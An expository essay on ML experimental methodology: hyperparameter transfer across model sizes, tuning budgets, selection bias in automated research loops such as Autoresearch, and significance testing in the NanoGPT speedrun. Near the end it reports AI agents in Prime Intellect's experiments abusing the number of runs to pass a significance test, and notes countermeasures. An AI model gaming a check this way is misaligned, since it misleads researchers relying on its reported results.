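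### Carrying settings to larger models

Few laboratories can afford to tune several optimisers on a very large model, so most tune on small models and use a rule to adjust the settings as the model grows. A rule that suits one optimiser may not suit another.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Muon's advantage seemed to shrink in larger models because its settings were scaled by unsuitable rules. They tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model, then used theory to adjust its learning rate for the width and depth of larger models, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below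 1.1.

Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If the loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, then for small changes

ΔC/C ≈ −(1/α) ΔL/L.

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 40% of compute, so settings that raise the loss by 0.5% would cancel a 10% speedup.

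Wen and colleagues' tuning procedure may have put Muon at a disadvantage at 1.2 billion parameters. They adjusted four of AdamW's settings, including weight decay, as the models grew, but only the learning rate for Muon, because its other settings had not seemed to need changing at smaller sizes. They also describe a full check of the extrapolated settings only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues checked all four of their optimisers on larger models and found that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay never helped. Still, the two studies used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

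Another response is to design optimisers whose settings need less adjustment. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of using weight decay. As models became deeper or wider, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary versions of AdamW and Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. These results come from Hyperball's inventors, and a further comparison at 8 billion parameters used settings chosen by hand for both methods.

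At the largest sizes, researchers have to rely on such rules. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA. To reduce tuning, they chose learning rates that gave every optimiser the same typical update size. Muon and SOAP reached lower losses than AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, warns that settings borrowed from AdamW can put a new method at a disadvantage. The comparison at the normal batch size may therefore understate Muon's lead, provided AdamW's learning rate was good. With larger batches, AdamW's learning rate also came from a scaling rule, so poor settings may have caused part of its decline.

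### Training recipes in architecture search

Architecture search has a similar problem with training recipes. A recipe includes the length of training, the learning rate and any random changes to the training images. If a team trains its new network with a better recipe than the older network had, the new one may score higher even if its structure is no better. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) argued that differences in training recipes could matter more than the architectures the searches found.

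One way to test a search method is to compare its results with those of architectures picked at random from the same set and trained with the same recipe. If the search does no better, its good results come from the recipe or from the set of possible networks, which people had designed. Li and Talwalkar tried random search with early stopping, which abandons weak candidates partway through training. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method of the time, on an image benchmark and a language benchmark. When they also let the candidates share weights, random search got the best result of any architecture-search method up to then on the language benchmark.

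The 2026 systems differ in how well they control for the training recipe. LESS includes results on NAS-Bench-201, where every search method uses the same stored training results, so none can benefit from a better recipe. The GraphIR experiments compare different descriptions of a network within the same code-evolution program. AgentNAS, however, compares its main results with other methods' published scores, which may reflect different recipes.

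AI agents that rewrite a whole training script make the problem harder because they can change the architecture and the recipe together. That doesn't affect the claim that the new script is better than the old one. To claim that the new architecture is better, researchers need to train each architecture with each recipe. If the new architecture is better only with the new recipe, they should say so.

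### Methods with different numbers of settings

Equal effort is hard to define when one method has more settings than another. Suppose that a third of the range of each setting gives good results, and that a run goes well only if every setting is in its good range. For a method with d settings, a random choice then succeeds with probability (1/3)^d, and at least one of k choices succeeds with probability

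1 − (1 − 3^(−d))^k.

With 23 trials, a method with two settings has a 93% chance of at least one good choice, but a method with four has only a 25% chance. The method with four settings would need about 218 trials to reach 93%. Giving both methods 23 trials favours the simpler one, but giving the other 218 hides that it is harder to use.

The example exaggerates the difficulty if some of the settings hardly matter, and researchers can test whether they matter. Muon leaves some weights to AdamW, so it has a second learning rate. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) sets this second rate to the value that worked best for AdamW alone. The study checked this choice by varying the rate from half to 2.8 times that value on models with 60 million parameters. The best loss changed by at most 0.021, less than the 0.03 to 0.20 by which Muon beat AdamW, so tuning this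 setting further could not have changed the winner.

A second reply is that difficulty of tuning is a property of the method and should count against it. AlgoPerf, the benchmark in which training algorithms race to a target, builds this into its rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced it, blamed the lack of a convincing way to compare training algorithms for stalled progress. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* describes the two sets of tuning rules in its first competition:

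| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What entrants submit | A method and one range of settings for all tasks | A method with no settings left to choose |
| Tuning allowed | Five trials per task, with the fastest one counting | Any tuning happens inside the run and counts as training time |
| Time limit | Standard | Three times the standard limit |
| Repetitions | Five, with the median counting | Five, with the median counting |

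Under external tuning, an entrant with a complicated method has to choose a tuning range narrow enough to search in five trials but wide enough to suit every task. The winner, a version of Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a tuned relative of AdamW. Only one self-tuning entry beat the self-tuning baseline, by about 8%. On the seven tasks that both completed, this entry was also about 10% faster than the external baseline, even though that baseline had five trials per task. The organisers concluded that a published training algorithm should come with its recommended settings or ranges and a tuning procedure. Applying these strict rules takes a lot of compute, with an average of 3,469 hours on an eight-GPU machine to score one external entry.

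An open contest instead lets people tune as much as they like. The AI company Prime Intellect describes one track of the NanoGPT speedrun in which the model and data are fixed, and entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. Improvements must exceed a noise threshold, so nobody wins by choosing a lucky seed. The Hyperball paper by Wen and colleagues lists results of 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,325 for tuned Muon. That ratio of 1.7 is larger than any speedup in their earlier study. Most entrants start from Muon, while the AdamW figure comes from a single run, so part of the difference is probably due to the extra work people have put into Muon.

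Researchers can also report results for several amounts of tuning. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser on each of four small tasks, then calculated how much worse the result would be, on average, if a user could try only a few of the 23.

| Combinations tried | Shortfall for AdamW | Shortfall for Muon |
|---|---|---|
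| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

The shortfall is the percentage by which the validation loss, averaged over all of training, exceeds that of the best combination. On the two language tasks, fully tuned Muon beat AdamW by 3.3% and 4.5% on this measure for the same amount of data. If the average shortfalls apply to those tasks, AdamW would be the better choice for someone with one guess, and Muon for someone with five.

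Akhtar and colleagues point out that equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equal coverage of the possible settings or equal tuning time. In their experiments, Muon processed data at 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed, so 23 trials with Muon would have taken two to three times as long. A faster implementation of Muon would reduce this difference.

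## What happens when the best of many results is reported

After tuning or searching, the researcher keeps the candidate with the best score and usually reports that score. Suppose someone trains the same model with 20 seeds and publishes the lowest loss. The winning model may well be the best of the 20, since its weights are now fixed. But the same training program produced all 20, and a 21st run will probably have a higher loss than the published one. Selection bias is the amount by which a candidate's measured score exceeds its true quality because people chose it for that score. It is also why mediocre configurations sometimes won in the experiments of Vermetten and colleagues.

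### The mean or the best run

In 2002, Eiben and Jelasity questioned the habit of comparing evolutionary algorithms by their averages. They argued that someone with a practical problem can run a search many times and use only the best solution, so the average may hardly matter. Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, rejected this argument. One of their objections is that other researchers cannot reproduce a best result. Researchers who repeat the experiment can expect a similar average, but the best run may have been a rare accident.

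The best result also depends on how many runs there were. If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 runs lies on average 1.5σ above the mean and the best of 100 lies 2.5σ above it. If two teams used the same program, a team with enough computers for 100 runs would on average report a result one standard deviation better than a team that could do only 10.

Still, some users do work the way Eiben and Jelasity had in mind. Someone who always runs a search ten times and keeps the best solution is in effect using a different method, one that takes ten runs each time. The best of ten is then the right figure to report, provided the paper states the number of runs and counts all ten as part of the method. The user must also be able to recognise the best solution, which is easy with circle packings, because their scores are exact, and harder when scores are noisy.

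One batch of ten runs gives only a single result for this new method, so its average needs more data. Oved and colleagues got it by averaging over all possible choices of k searches from 40. Gideoni and colleagues did something similar for the mathematical problems on which they compared simple sampling with ShinkaEvolve. They had 2,000 independently sampled programs per problem and wanted the chance that a budget of k programs would include at least one as good as ShinkaEvolve's. If c of the n programs are that good, the chance is

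1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With two good programs among 2,000, for example, a budget of 500 would find one 44% of the time. Reporting only the best of the 2,000 would hide the other 56%.

### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose k candidates are all equally good and each gets one noisy score, with standard deviation σ. The winner's expected lead over the true average is m_k σ, where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve:

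| Candidates | Expected lead of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6σ |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 50 | 2.2σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |

This lead is entirely selection bias and would, on average, disappear in a fresh test of the winner. The bias keeps growing as more candidates are compared, though slowly after the first few.

Real candidates differ in quality. If their true qualities also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the winner's expected lead is m_k √(τ² + σ²). It splits into

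real advantage = m_k τ²/√(τ² + σ²), and luck = m_k σ²/√(τ² + σ²).

When τ equals σ, half of the lead is real. In architecture search, the real share can be much smaller. In Li and Talwalkar's experiment with random search, the true accuracy of networks from different searches varied by about 0.05 points, while accuracy varied by 0.12 points between training seeds. If someone trained ten such networks once each and kept the best, its expected lead over the average would be 0.20 points, of which only 0.03 would be real.

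More training runs per network would reduce the bias and improve the choice of network. With ten runs of each, the expected published lead would fall to 0.10 points, but the real part of it would rise to 0.06.

### Loops that keep every new record

Many AI research agents don't choose once at the end. They edit a training script, run it, keep the edit if the score beats the best so far, and build the next edit on top of it. Suppose that none of the edits has any effect. The original script and the n edited versions then give n + 1 scores from the same distribution. Each of the first i scores is equally likely to be the best of them, so the ith score sets a record with probability 1/i. The expected number of edits kept is therefore

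1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1).

On average, 100 worthless edits would produce 4.2 new best scores by chance. A chart of the best score so far would show these improvements coming often at first and then more rarely, as they also do in a successful search.

A lucky record also makes real improvements harder to find. The best of 20 scores from equally good scripts is typically about 1.9σ better than the scripts' true average. An edit with a real benefit of 1σ then has only a 19% chance of beating that record, compared with a 76% chance of beating a fresh score of the current script.

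Real improvements also make it easier for worthless edits to be kept. A large gain replaces the old record, which was raised by luck, with a single ordinary score from a better script, and the next worthless edit has an even chance of beating that score. Suppose 82 edits include three large gains, evenly spaced, and 79 edits that do nothing. The loop should keep the three real gains and an average of between 10 and 11 of the others, by the same formula.

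### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released Autoresearch in March 2026. A human writes instructions in plain English, and an AI agent edits a training script of about 630 lines. Each edit gets one five-minute training run and one score, the validation loss in bits per byte. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, by the investor Garry Tan, reproduces the project's chart of a session, titled "83 Experiments, 15 Kept Improvements". The first of the 15 is labeled "baseline", so the agent probably kept 14 of 82 edits.

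If all 82 had been worthless, the expected number kept would have been 4.0, and the chance of 14 or more would have been under one in 10,000. Some of the edits therefore helped. But 14 is also about what three large gains and 79 useless edits would produce, so the count doesn't show that most of them helped. (Many edits make a script worse, which lowers the number kept by luck.)

At least one of the 14 had no merit as a training method. In a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last kept edit changed the random seed from 42 to 137. In a later session, neither seed 137 nor another kept edit, a 5% warm-up, helped again. The other edits include a smaller batch, narrower attention windows and several new learning rates. All of these are plausible, but each was scored only once, so their gains can't be distinguished from the effect of changing the seed.

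Another commenter in the same discussion asked how the agent compared with ordinary automatic tuning. Karpathy replied that, among other advantages, an agent works step by step and can narrow in on a good setting as in a binary search, whereas a sweep wastes compute on values that are clearly bad. That is true if the scores are reliable. With one noisy score per value, the worse of two values often scores better when the true difference is small, and each such mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

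The New Guard, a technology blog, illustrates the problem with an account of running Autoresearch on a laptop. The agent kept 7 of 33 experiments in a first session, then ran 94 more overnight. About 60 of those were within 0.005 bits per byte of the baseline. The agent then reran one configuration with a different seed and found a noise floor of about ±0.005. It later described much of its earlier analysis as "reading tea leaves in noise", but it still kept an edit that had improved the loss by 0.003, which is less than the noise floor.

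The best loss was 1.1001 after the first session and 1.0985 after the overnight session, an improvement of less than a third of the noise floor. The overnight session's main discovery, that a narrower attention window lets the model take more training steps in five minutes, may still be real. Cutting the window from half of the context to a quarter lowered the loss by 0.011. Cutting it to an eighth lowered the loss by only another 0.003, and a sixteenth scored almost the same as an eighth. The evidence supports a narrower window than the default but doesn't show which width is best.

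### Counting the edits and measuring the gain

A comparison of several searches shows that the number of kept edits is a rough guide at best. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* reports that agents kept 45 of 1,197 trials across three tasks. The tasks were training a small language model under a size limit (Parameter Golf), training another in a fixed time (NanoChat-D12), and training an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible. The last column of the table gives the harmonic sum for each search. This sum is too high where trials crashed or broke the rules, since those trials could not set records.

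| Search | Edits tried | Edits kept | Expected if all were worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, published chart | 82 | 14 | 4.0 |
| Autoresearch, larger session reported by Tan | 275 | 28 | 5.2 |
| The New Guard, first session | 33 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Specialist agents, Parameter Golf | 900 | 36 | 6.4 |
| Specialist agents, NanoChat-D12 | 200 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Specialist agents, image classifier | 97 | 4 | 4.2 |

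(For the larger Autoresearch session, the table assumes that Tan's figures of 276 experiments and 29 improvements include the baseline.)

Luck is a very poor explanation of the NanoChat-D12 result, even though the agents kept almost exactly as many edits as would be expected by chance. Their score on CORE, an average over 22 language tests, rose from 0.162 to 0.224. When a larger model from the same program was trained seven times, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.005. If the noise is at all similar here, the gain is about 12 standard deviations, whereas the best of 200 equal candidates would typically be less than three standard deviations above average. One of the edits also has an obvious mechanism. An agent replaced slow attention code, and later agents used the time saved to train on more data.

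In Parameter Golf, by contrast, far more edits were kept than would be expected by luck, but together the 36 edits lowered the loss by only 0.0088 bits per byte, an average of 0.00024 each. OpenAI, which set up Parameter Golf as a public contest, accepts a new record only if it improves the loss by at least 0.005 nats (roughly 0.0072 bits per byte, by OpenAI's conversion), with enough repeated runs to support the claim. The total gain meets the size requirement, but the average gain per edit is about 30 times too small, so we cannot tell from the trial log which of the 36 belong in the final recipe.

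The image-classifier result also depends on the baseline. The original recipe's developers had reported a time of 27.3 seconds, and the same code took 26.4 seconds when the researchers ran it ten times on their own equipment. They used their own time as the baseline, which put the agents' gain at 4.6%. With the published time, the gain would have been 7.9%.

### Whether the gains carry over to a larger model

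Karpathy tested a set of Autoresearch's edits outside the loop that had chosen them. The edits came from a private version of the program, not from the published 83-experiment session. Fortune (2026) reports that this version ran about 700 experiments over two days and kept 20 changes. The search used a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model.

The results appear in *Leaderboard*, the record file of nanochat, Karpathy's open program for training small language models. The contest is a fixed-target comparison in which entrants train a model on eight GPUs until it beats 0.2565, the CORE score of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The shortest training time wins. With Autoresearch's changes, the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

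Scores measured against this target are quite noisy. Karpathy ran the previous record seven times with identical commands, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven missed the target. The average passed it by 0.0006, less than a third of the standard error of that average. One run at these settings would have had roughly an even chance of producing a valid record, and an entrant who kept trying would soon have succeeded. For a record from February, the file lists only one run, which passed by 0.0013.

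The evidence for Autoresearch's changes is better. Karpathy's five identical runs averaged a CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for the previous record, with 8% less training data. If both sets of runs have the same spread, the difference is almost four standard errors. Validation loss was also slightly lower, at 0.71808 compared with 0.71854. The agent had selected its edits by validation loss on a smaller model, so CORE on a larger model was a fairly independent test. Lucky scores during the search could not have raised the CORE scores.

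The test measures the combined effect of the changes. Some of them may do nothing, and finding out which would take more runs, removing one change at a time. But someone who only wants to train the model faster doesn't need to know which changes helped.

Testing on other data also matters because a loop that uses the same validation text hundreds of times may keep edits that happen to suit that text, and new seeds would not reveal this. VentureBeat reports that one researcher asked in the project's discussion forum whether so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set. The 22 tests in CORE give some reassurance about the package that Karpathy tested, but none about the edits in the published session.

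### Agent scaffolds and staged re-testing

Gideoni and colleagues measured the effects of selection bias more directly. They studied searches for scaffolds, which are fixed procedures for calling a language model several times to answer a question. A scaffold may ask for several solutions and then have the model check them. They compared ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, another code-evolution system, with independent sampling of 50 working scaffolds. All the scaffolds called the same small model, GPT-4.1-nano, at most ten times per question.

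The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on the 30 mathematics questions of AIME 2024, with three attempts at each. The researchers then tested the winners on AIME 2025, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every search method. No search had selected majority voting, a simple procedure that asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by only about 5 points, which would be explained if the 2025 questions were harder, as they probably were. On the new questions, majority voting beat all the scaffolds the searches had found.

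Selection bias can account for much of the remaining drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point would take over 60 attempts per question. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three attempts, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is. This is only a rough check, because the estimate comes from one majority-voting scaffold and the 2025 questions.

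They also evaluated the winning scaffolds ten more times on each set of questions. Accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the searches had reported, and because the questions were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the drop. Independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared. A random evaluation of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a random evaluation of the scaffold from independent sampling 49% of the time.

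Testing every scaffold 60 times would cost 20 times as much as testing it three times, and a standard evaluation already costs between $1 and $10. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend staged re-testing, which they call an evaluation cascade. Every candidate gets a short first test, and only the most promising ones get a longer second test. For example, giving 50 scaffolds three passes each through the questions, then giving the best ten another ten passes each, takes 150 + 100 = 250 passes, half of what ten passes for every scaffold would take. The method is similar to racing, but with fixed stages.

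The second stage helps most if it uses only the new scores, because the finalists were chosen using the first ones. With ten passes, the standard deviation falls to about 1.2 points, and the best of ten equally good finalists would appear about 1.9 points better than it is, instead of 5. A third set of runs, for the winner alone, would remove the remaining bias from the published figure.

In the experiment, independent sampling with staged re-testing found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions than every scaffold chosen without such re-testing, and about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Better measurement therefore helped more than a more elaborate search. The result is less encouraging for automated design, because a person could have written the majority vote in a minute.

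The second stage ranked scaffolds by their probability of dominance, the chance that a random evaluation of one scaffold beats a random evaluation of each of its rivals. Gideoni and colleagues prefer this to comparing averages. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but usually loses. Still, the second is better for a user who wants the most correct answers over many uses. Probability of dominance also doesn't correct selection bias by itself, so the second stage's benefit probably comes mostly from the extra evaluations.

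The same approach would suit a loop like Autoresearch. Suppose the loop has measured the current script's average loss accurately, and an edit must first beat that average by one standard deviation in a single run. About 16% of worthless edits, or 13 out of 82, would pass. Each of these then gets three new runs, whose average must beat the current script's by at least the same margin. That takes 39 extra runs, or three and a quarter hours, plus more runs to measure each newly accepted script. On average, 0.5 worthless edits would be accepted instead of 4.

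An edit with a real gain of two standard deviations would pass both stages 81% of the time, but one with a gain of half a standard deviation would pass only 6%. Looser thresholds would keep more edits with small gains, but also more worthless ones.

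## What a significance test adds

Even after new test runs, a winner's lead may be luck, so the experimenter has to decide how large a lead to accept as real. Researchers in evolutionary computation usually do this with a significance test. They start from a null hypothesis, for example that two methods produce results from the same distribution. They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05 or 0.01, they call the difference significant.

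When a comparison gives p = 0.03, the chance that the methods are equally good depends partly on how many of the ideas tested were good, so it isn't necessarily 3%, as people often assume. Suppose a team tests 25 changes to a training program, only one of which helps, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real gain). It can expect 0.8 correct discoveries and 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false ones, so about 60% of its discoveries would be false. A large p-value doesn't show that two methods are equal, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

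### Ranks and averages

For two methods on one problem, the usual choice is the rank-sum test, also known as the Mann–Whitney test. It uses only the order of the results. Suppose two methods have these errors in seven runs each:

| Method | Errors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 100 | 25 |
| B | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 19 |

When all 14 results are ranked from lowest to highest, A's take places 1 to 6 and 14, which add up to 35. If the methods were the same, each of the 3,432 ways of giving seven of the 14 places to A would be equally likely. A total at least as extreme as 35, in either direction, occurs in 90 of them, so p = 90/3,432 = 0.026.

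The rank test therefore favours A, although B has the lower average error. A t-test, which compares averages, shows no significant difference (p is about 0.65) because A's one terrible run makes its average very uncertain. The rank test instead reflects how often a run of A beats a run of B, which happens in 42 of the 49 possible pairings. That matters to someone who can discard a disastrous result and start again, but someone who has to use every result may be better off with B.

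Derrac, García and colleagues (2011), in *A Practical Tutorial on the Use of Nonparametric Statistical Tests*, recommend rank-based tests for evolutionary computation, where results often violate the assumptions of the t-test. Rank tests work well with unusual distributions, but they don't measure how bad a failure was. This matters because some search methods differ mainly in their rare failures.

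### Paired results and several tests at once

The signed-rank test compares results that come in pairs. The experimenter takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommended this test for comparing two learning methods across many datasets, with one pair of scores per dataset.

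Jeong and colleagues used it for their ten-seed comparison of AgentNAS before and after its final search. On Chesseract, a task about predicting the outcome of chess games, the search lowered the average error from 36.6% to 34.6%. The ranks of the seeds on which it made things worse add up to only 3, out of a total of 55. Ten differences can have 1,024 patterns of plus and minus signs, and only five of these give a sum of 3 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 5/1,024, or 0.005. (A one-sided test counts only differences in the direction of the claim.)

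The p-values for two other tasks, Spherical and CIFARTile, were 0.014 and 0.042. On the remaining three tasks, the average error was slightly higher after the search, and p was above 0.6.

Six tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the search never helps and the tests are independent. Holm's correction caps that chance at 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Chesseract passes, since 0.005 is below 0.0083. Spherical fails, since 0.014 is above 0.01, and CIFARTile also fails because the procedure stops there.

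The other two results are still evidence that the search helps. If it never helped, three or more of the six tests would give p-values below 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time. The search almost certainly helps on some of these tasks, but Chesseract is the only one where we can say so with the usual confidence.

### Many methods on many problems

Comparing every pair among many methods would require a lot of tests, so researchers often start with the Friedman test. It ranks the k methods on each of N problems and checks whether their average ranks R_j differ by more than chance would explain:

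χ² = (12N/(k(k + 1))) × (Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4).

If an overall test finds that the methods differ, a follow-up test compares individual methods. Demšar describes two kinds. The Nemenyi test compares all pairs, and a difference is significant if the average ranks differ by at least q√(k(k + 1)/(6N)), where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q depends on k. The other kind compares one chosen method with each of the others and applies Holm's correction.

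Jeong and colleagues report average ranks for six methods on ten tasks, including two stages of AgentNAS itself. These give χ² = 25.7 and p of about 0.0001, so the methods clearly differ. With AgentNAS (average rank 1.50) as the chosen method, the follow-up looks like this:

| Compared with AgentNAS | Average rank | Gap | p | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, a standard network | 5.00 | 3.50 | 0.00003 | 0.010 |
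| einspace, a search method | 4.35 | 2.85 | 0.0007 | 0.0125 |
| GAEA DARTS, a search method | 4.25 | 2.75 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Networks designed by experts | 3.60 | 2.10 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| AgentNAS before its final search | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.050 |

AgentNAS passes the significance test against the first four. The Nemenyi test requires a gap of 2.38, so AgentNAS's lead over the expert designs would not be significant. Yet AgentNAS had a lower error than the expert designs on all ten tasks. A two-sided signed-rank test on the ten pairs of errors gives p = 2/1,024, or 0.002.

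The Nemenyi result is weaker partly because the test corrects for comparing all 15 pairs, and partly because a gap in average rank depends on which other methods are in the table. Leaving out the earlier stage of AgentNAS would reduce the gap to the experts from 2.1 ranks to 1.5 and raise the p-value from 0.012 to 0.034, even though neither method's scores would change. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016) made this objection in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* and recommended pairwise tests such as the signed-rank test. Their recommendation seems right when the claim is about two particular methods.

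None of these tests accounts for the table having only one run per task. Three of the ten tasks also have averages over ten seeds, and AgentNAS still beats the expert designs on all three.

The choice of problems can change a significance test's result too. Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *SELECTOR*, ran CMA-ES and two other metaheuristics 30 times on each of 222 test problems from five well-known suites. They applied the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to each suite separately and got conflicting results. The suites probably favour different algorithms, but they also differ in size. With three methods, the Nemenyi test requires a gap of 0.86 in average rank for significance on the smallest suite, which has 15 problems, and only 0.30 on the largest, which has 120. The same true gap could therefore be significant on the largest suite but not on the smallest. The largest suite also consists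 of five versions each of 24 functions. If the versions behave alike, it contains only 24 independent problems, and the required gap should be 0.68.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Few areas of AI research require significance tests, but the NanoGPT speedrun does. Entrants try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) requires them to submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their mean loss is at most 3.28. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

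A one-sided t-test is the natural way to check this. If n runs have an average loss of m and a standard deviation of s, then

t = (3.28 − m)/(s/√n).

Suppose the average is 3.2785 and the standard deviation is 0.0015. With ten runs, t is 3.16 and p is 0.006, so the result passes the test, which requires a t above 2.82. If the same average and standard deviation came from five runs, the result would fail, because t would drop to 2.24 (p = 0.04) and the requirement would rise to 3.75. The requirement is higher because five runs give a poorer estimate of the spread.

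A record submission from May 2026 shows how easily people can mix up the hypotheses. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes work by three Yale students who tried a couple of dozen changes to the record program. One change worked, a correction to the attention layers with a strength that the model learns during training. They ran each version ten times on H200 GPUs:

| Version | Steps | Time | Average loss | Standard deviation |
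|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Previous record, shortened | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| With the correction, shortened | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

djdumpling gives a p-value of about 0.0014 for the improvement in loss over the previous record. That figure matches a test of the new version against the target of 3.28. A test of the new version against the previous record gives about 0.10, which is not significant.

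The mistake doesn't affect the record, because the rules require a loss below the target and a shorter time, and the time fell by 0.55 seconds, more than seven standard errors. It also doesn't suggest that the correction is useless. In the fair comparison, between the two versions with 1,410 steps, the correction lowered the loss by 0.0045, about ten standard errors. Shortening the training then used up most of that improvement.

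On this machine, ten runs of the previous record would not have passed the speedrun's significance test (p is about 0.12), but the record may well have passed on the official hardware or with more runs.

An entrant can claim a faster record by doing more runs. With a standard deviation of 0.0015, the loss has to average 3.2787 or less over ten runs, but only 3.2794 or less over forty. In the students' experiment, removing 30 steps raised the loss by 0.00375, or 0.000125 per step. An entrant with ten runs therefore needs about 11 extra steps, or 0.6 seconds, to meet the safety margin, while an entrant with forty runs needs fewer than 5. The difference of 0.3 seconds is more than half of the gain that set this record.

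The rules exempt changes from significance testing if they affect only how fast the computer works, such as sending data between GPUs more efficiently, since these should leave the loss unchanged. However, the holder of record 24 ran statistical tests and found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had a mean loss of 3.281, which is 0.001 above the target. Jordan and colleagues trace the excess to an earlier change in how the program stored some numbers in 8 bits. Nobody had tested that change because it was part of a re-timing and not a new record. They let the four records stand because the cause was probably easy to fix. But record 23 had improved on record 22 by only 0.7 seconds, and the extra training steps needed to remove the excess loss could cancel a gain of that size.

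### AI agents and repeated attempts

In the speedrun's optimiser track, entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings. The track counts training steps instead of seconds and requires results to beat the target by a margin that allows for noise. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, that worked on this track for about two weeks in the spring. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The archive, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, contains 10,428 runs, about 2,200 by Opus and 8,200 by GPT-5.5.

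With so many runs available, an agent can keep adding seeds to a borderline recipe until it passes. A p-value assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of runs beforehand. If someone tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first success, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. At one point Opus fairly judged that trying new seeds on a borderline recipe would be a lottery, but Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, reports that other models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the test.

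In the August experiment, agents based on 18 AI models could no longer do this. To claim a record, an agent had to start a program that trained its recipe eight times with seeds it could not change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 (3.28 − 0.004/√8). Prime Intellect says a recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts. The tuned baseline, which the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps, needed 3,290 to pass this stricter test.

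A fixed margin does not account for how much a particular recipe's results vary. The one-in-a-thousand chance of a false pass assumes a standard deviation of about 0.0013, but some changes make training less stable. When the Yale students varied the length of the training texts during a run, the standard deviation rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023. At 0.0023, a recipe with a true mean of exactly 3.28 would pass the August test about 4% of the time. A t-test would adjust for this, but with eight runs it needs a larger margin for ordinary recipes.

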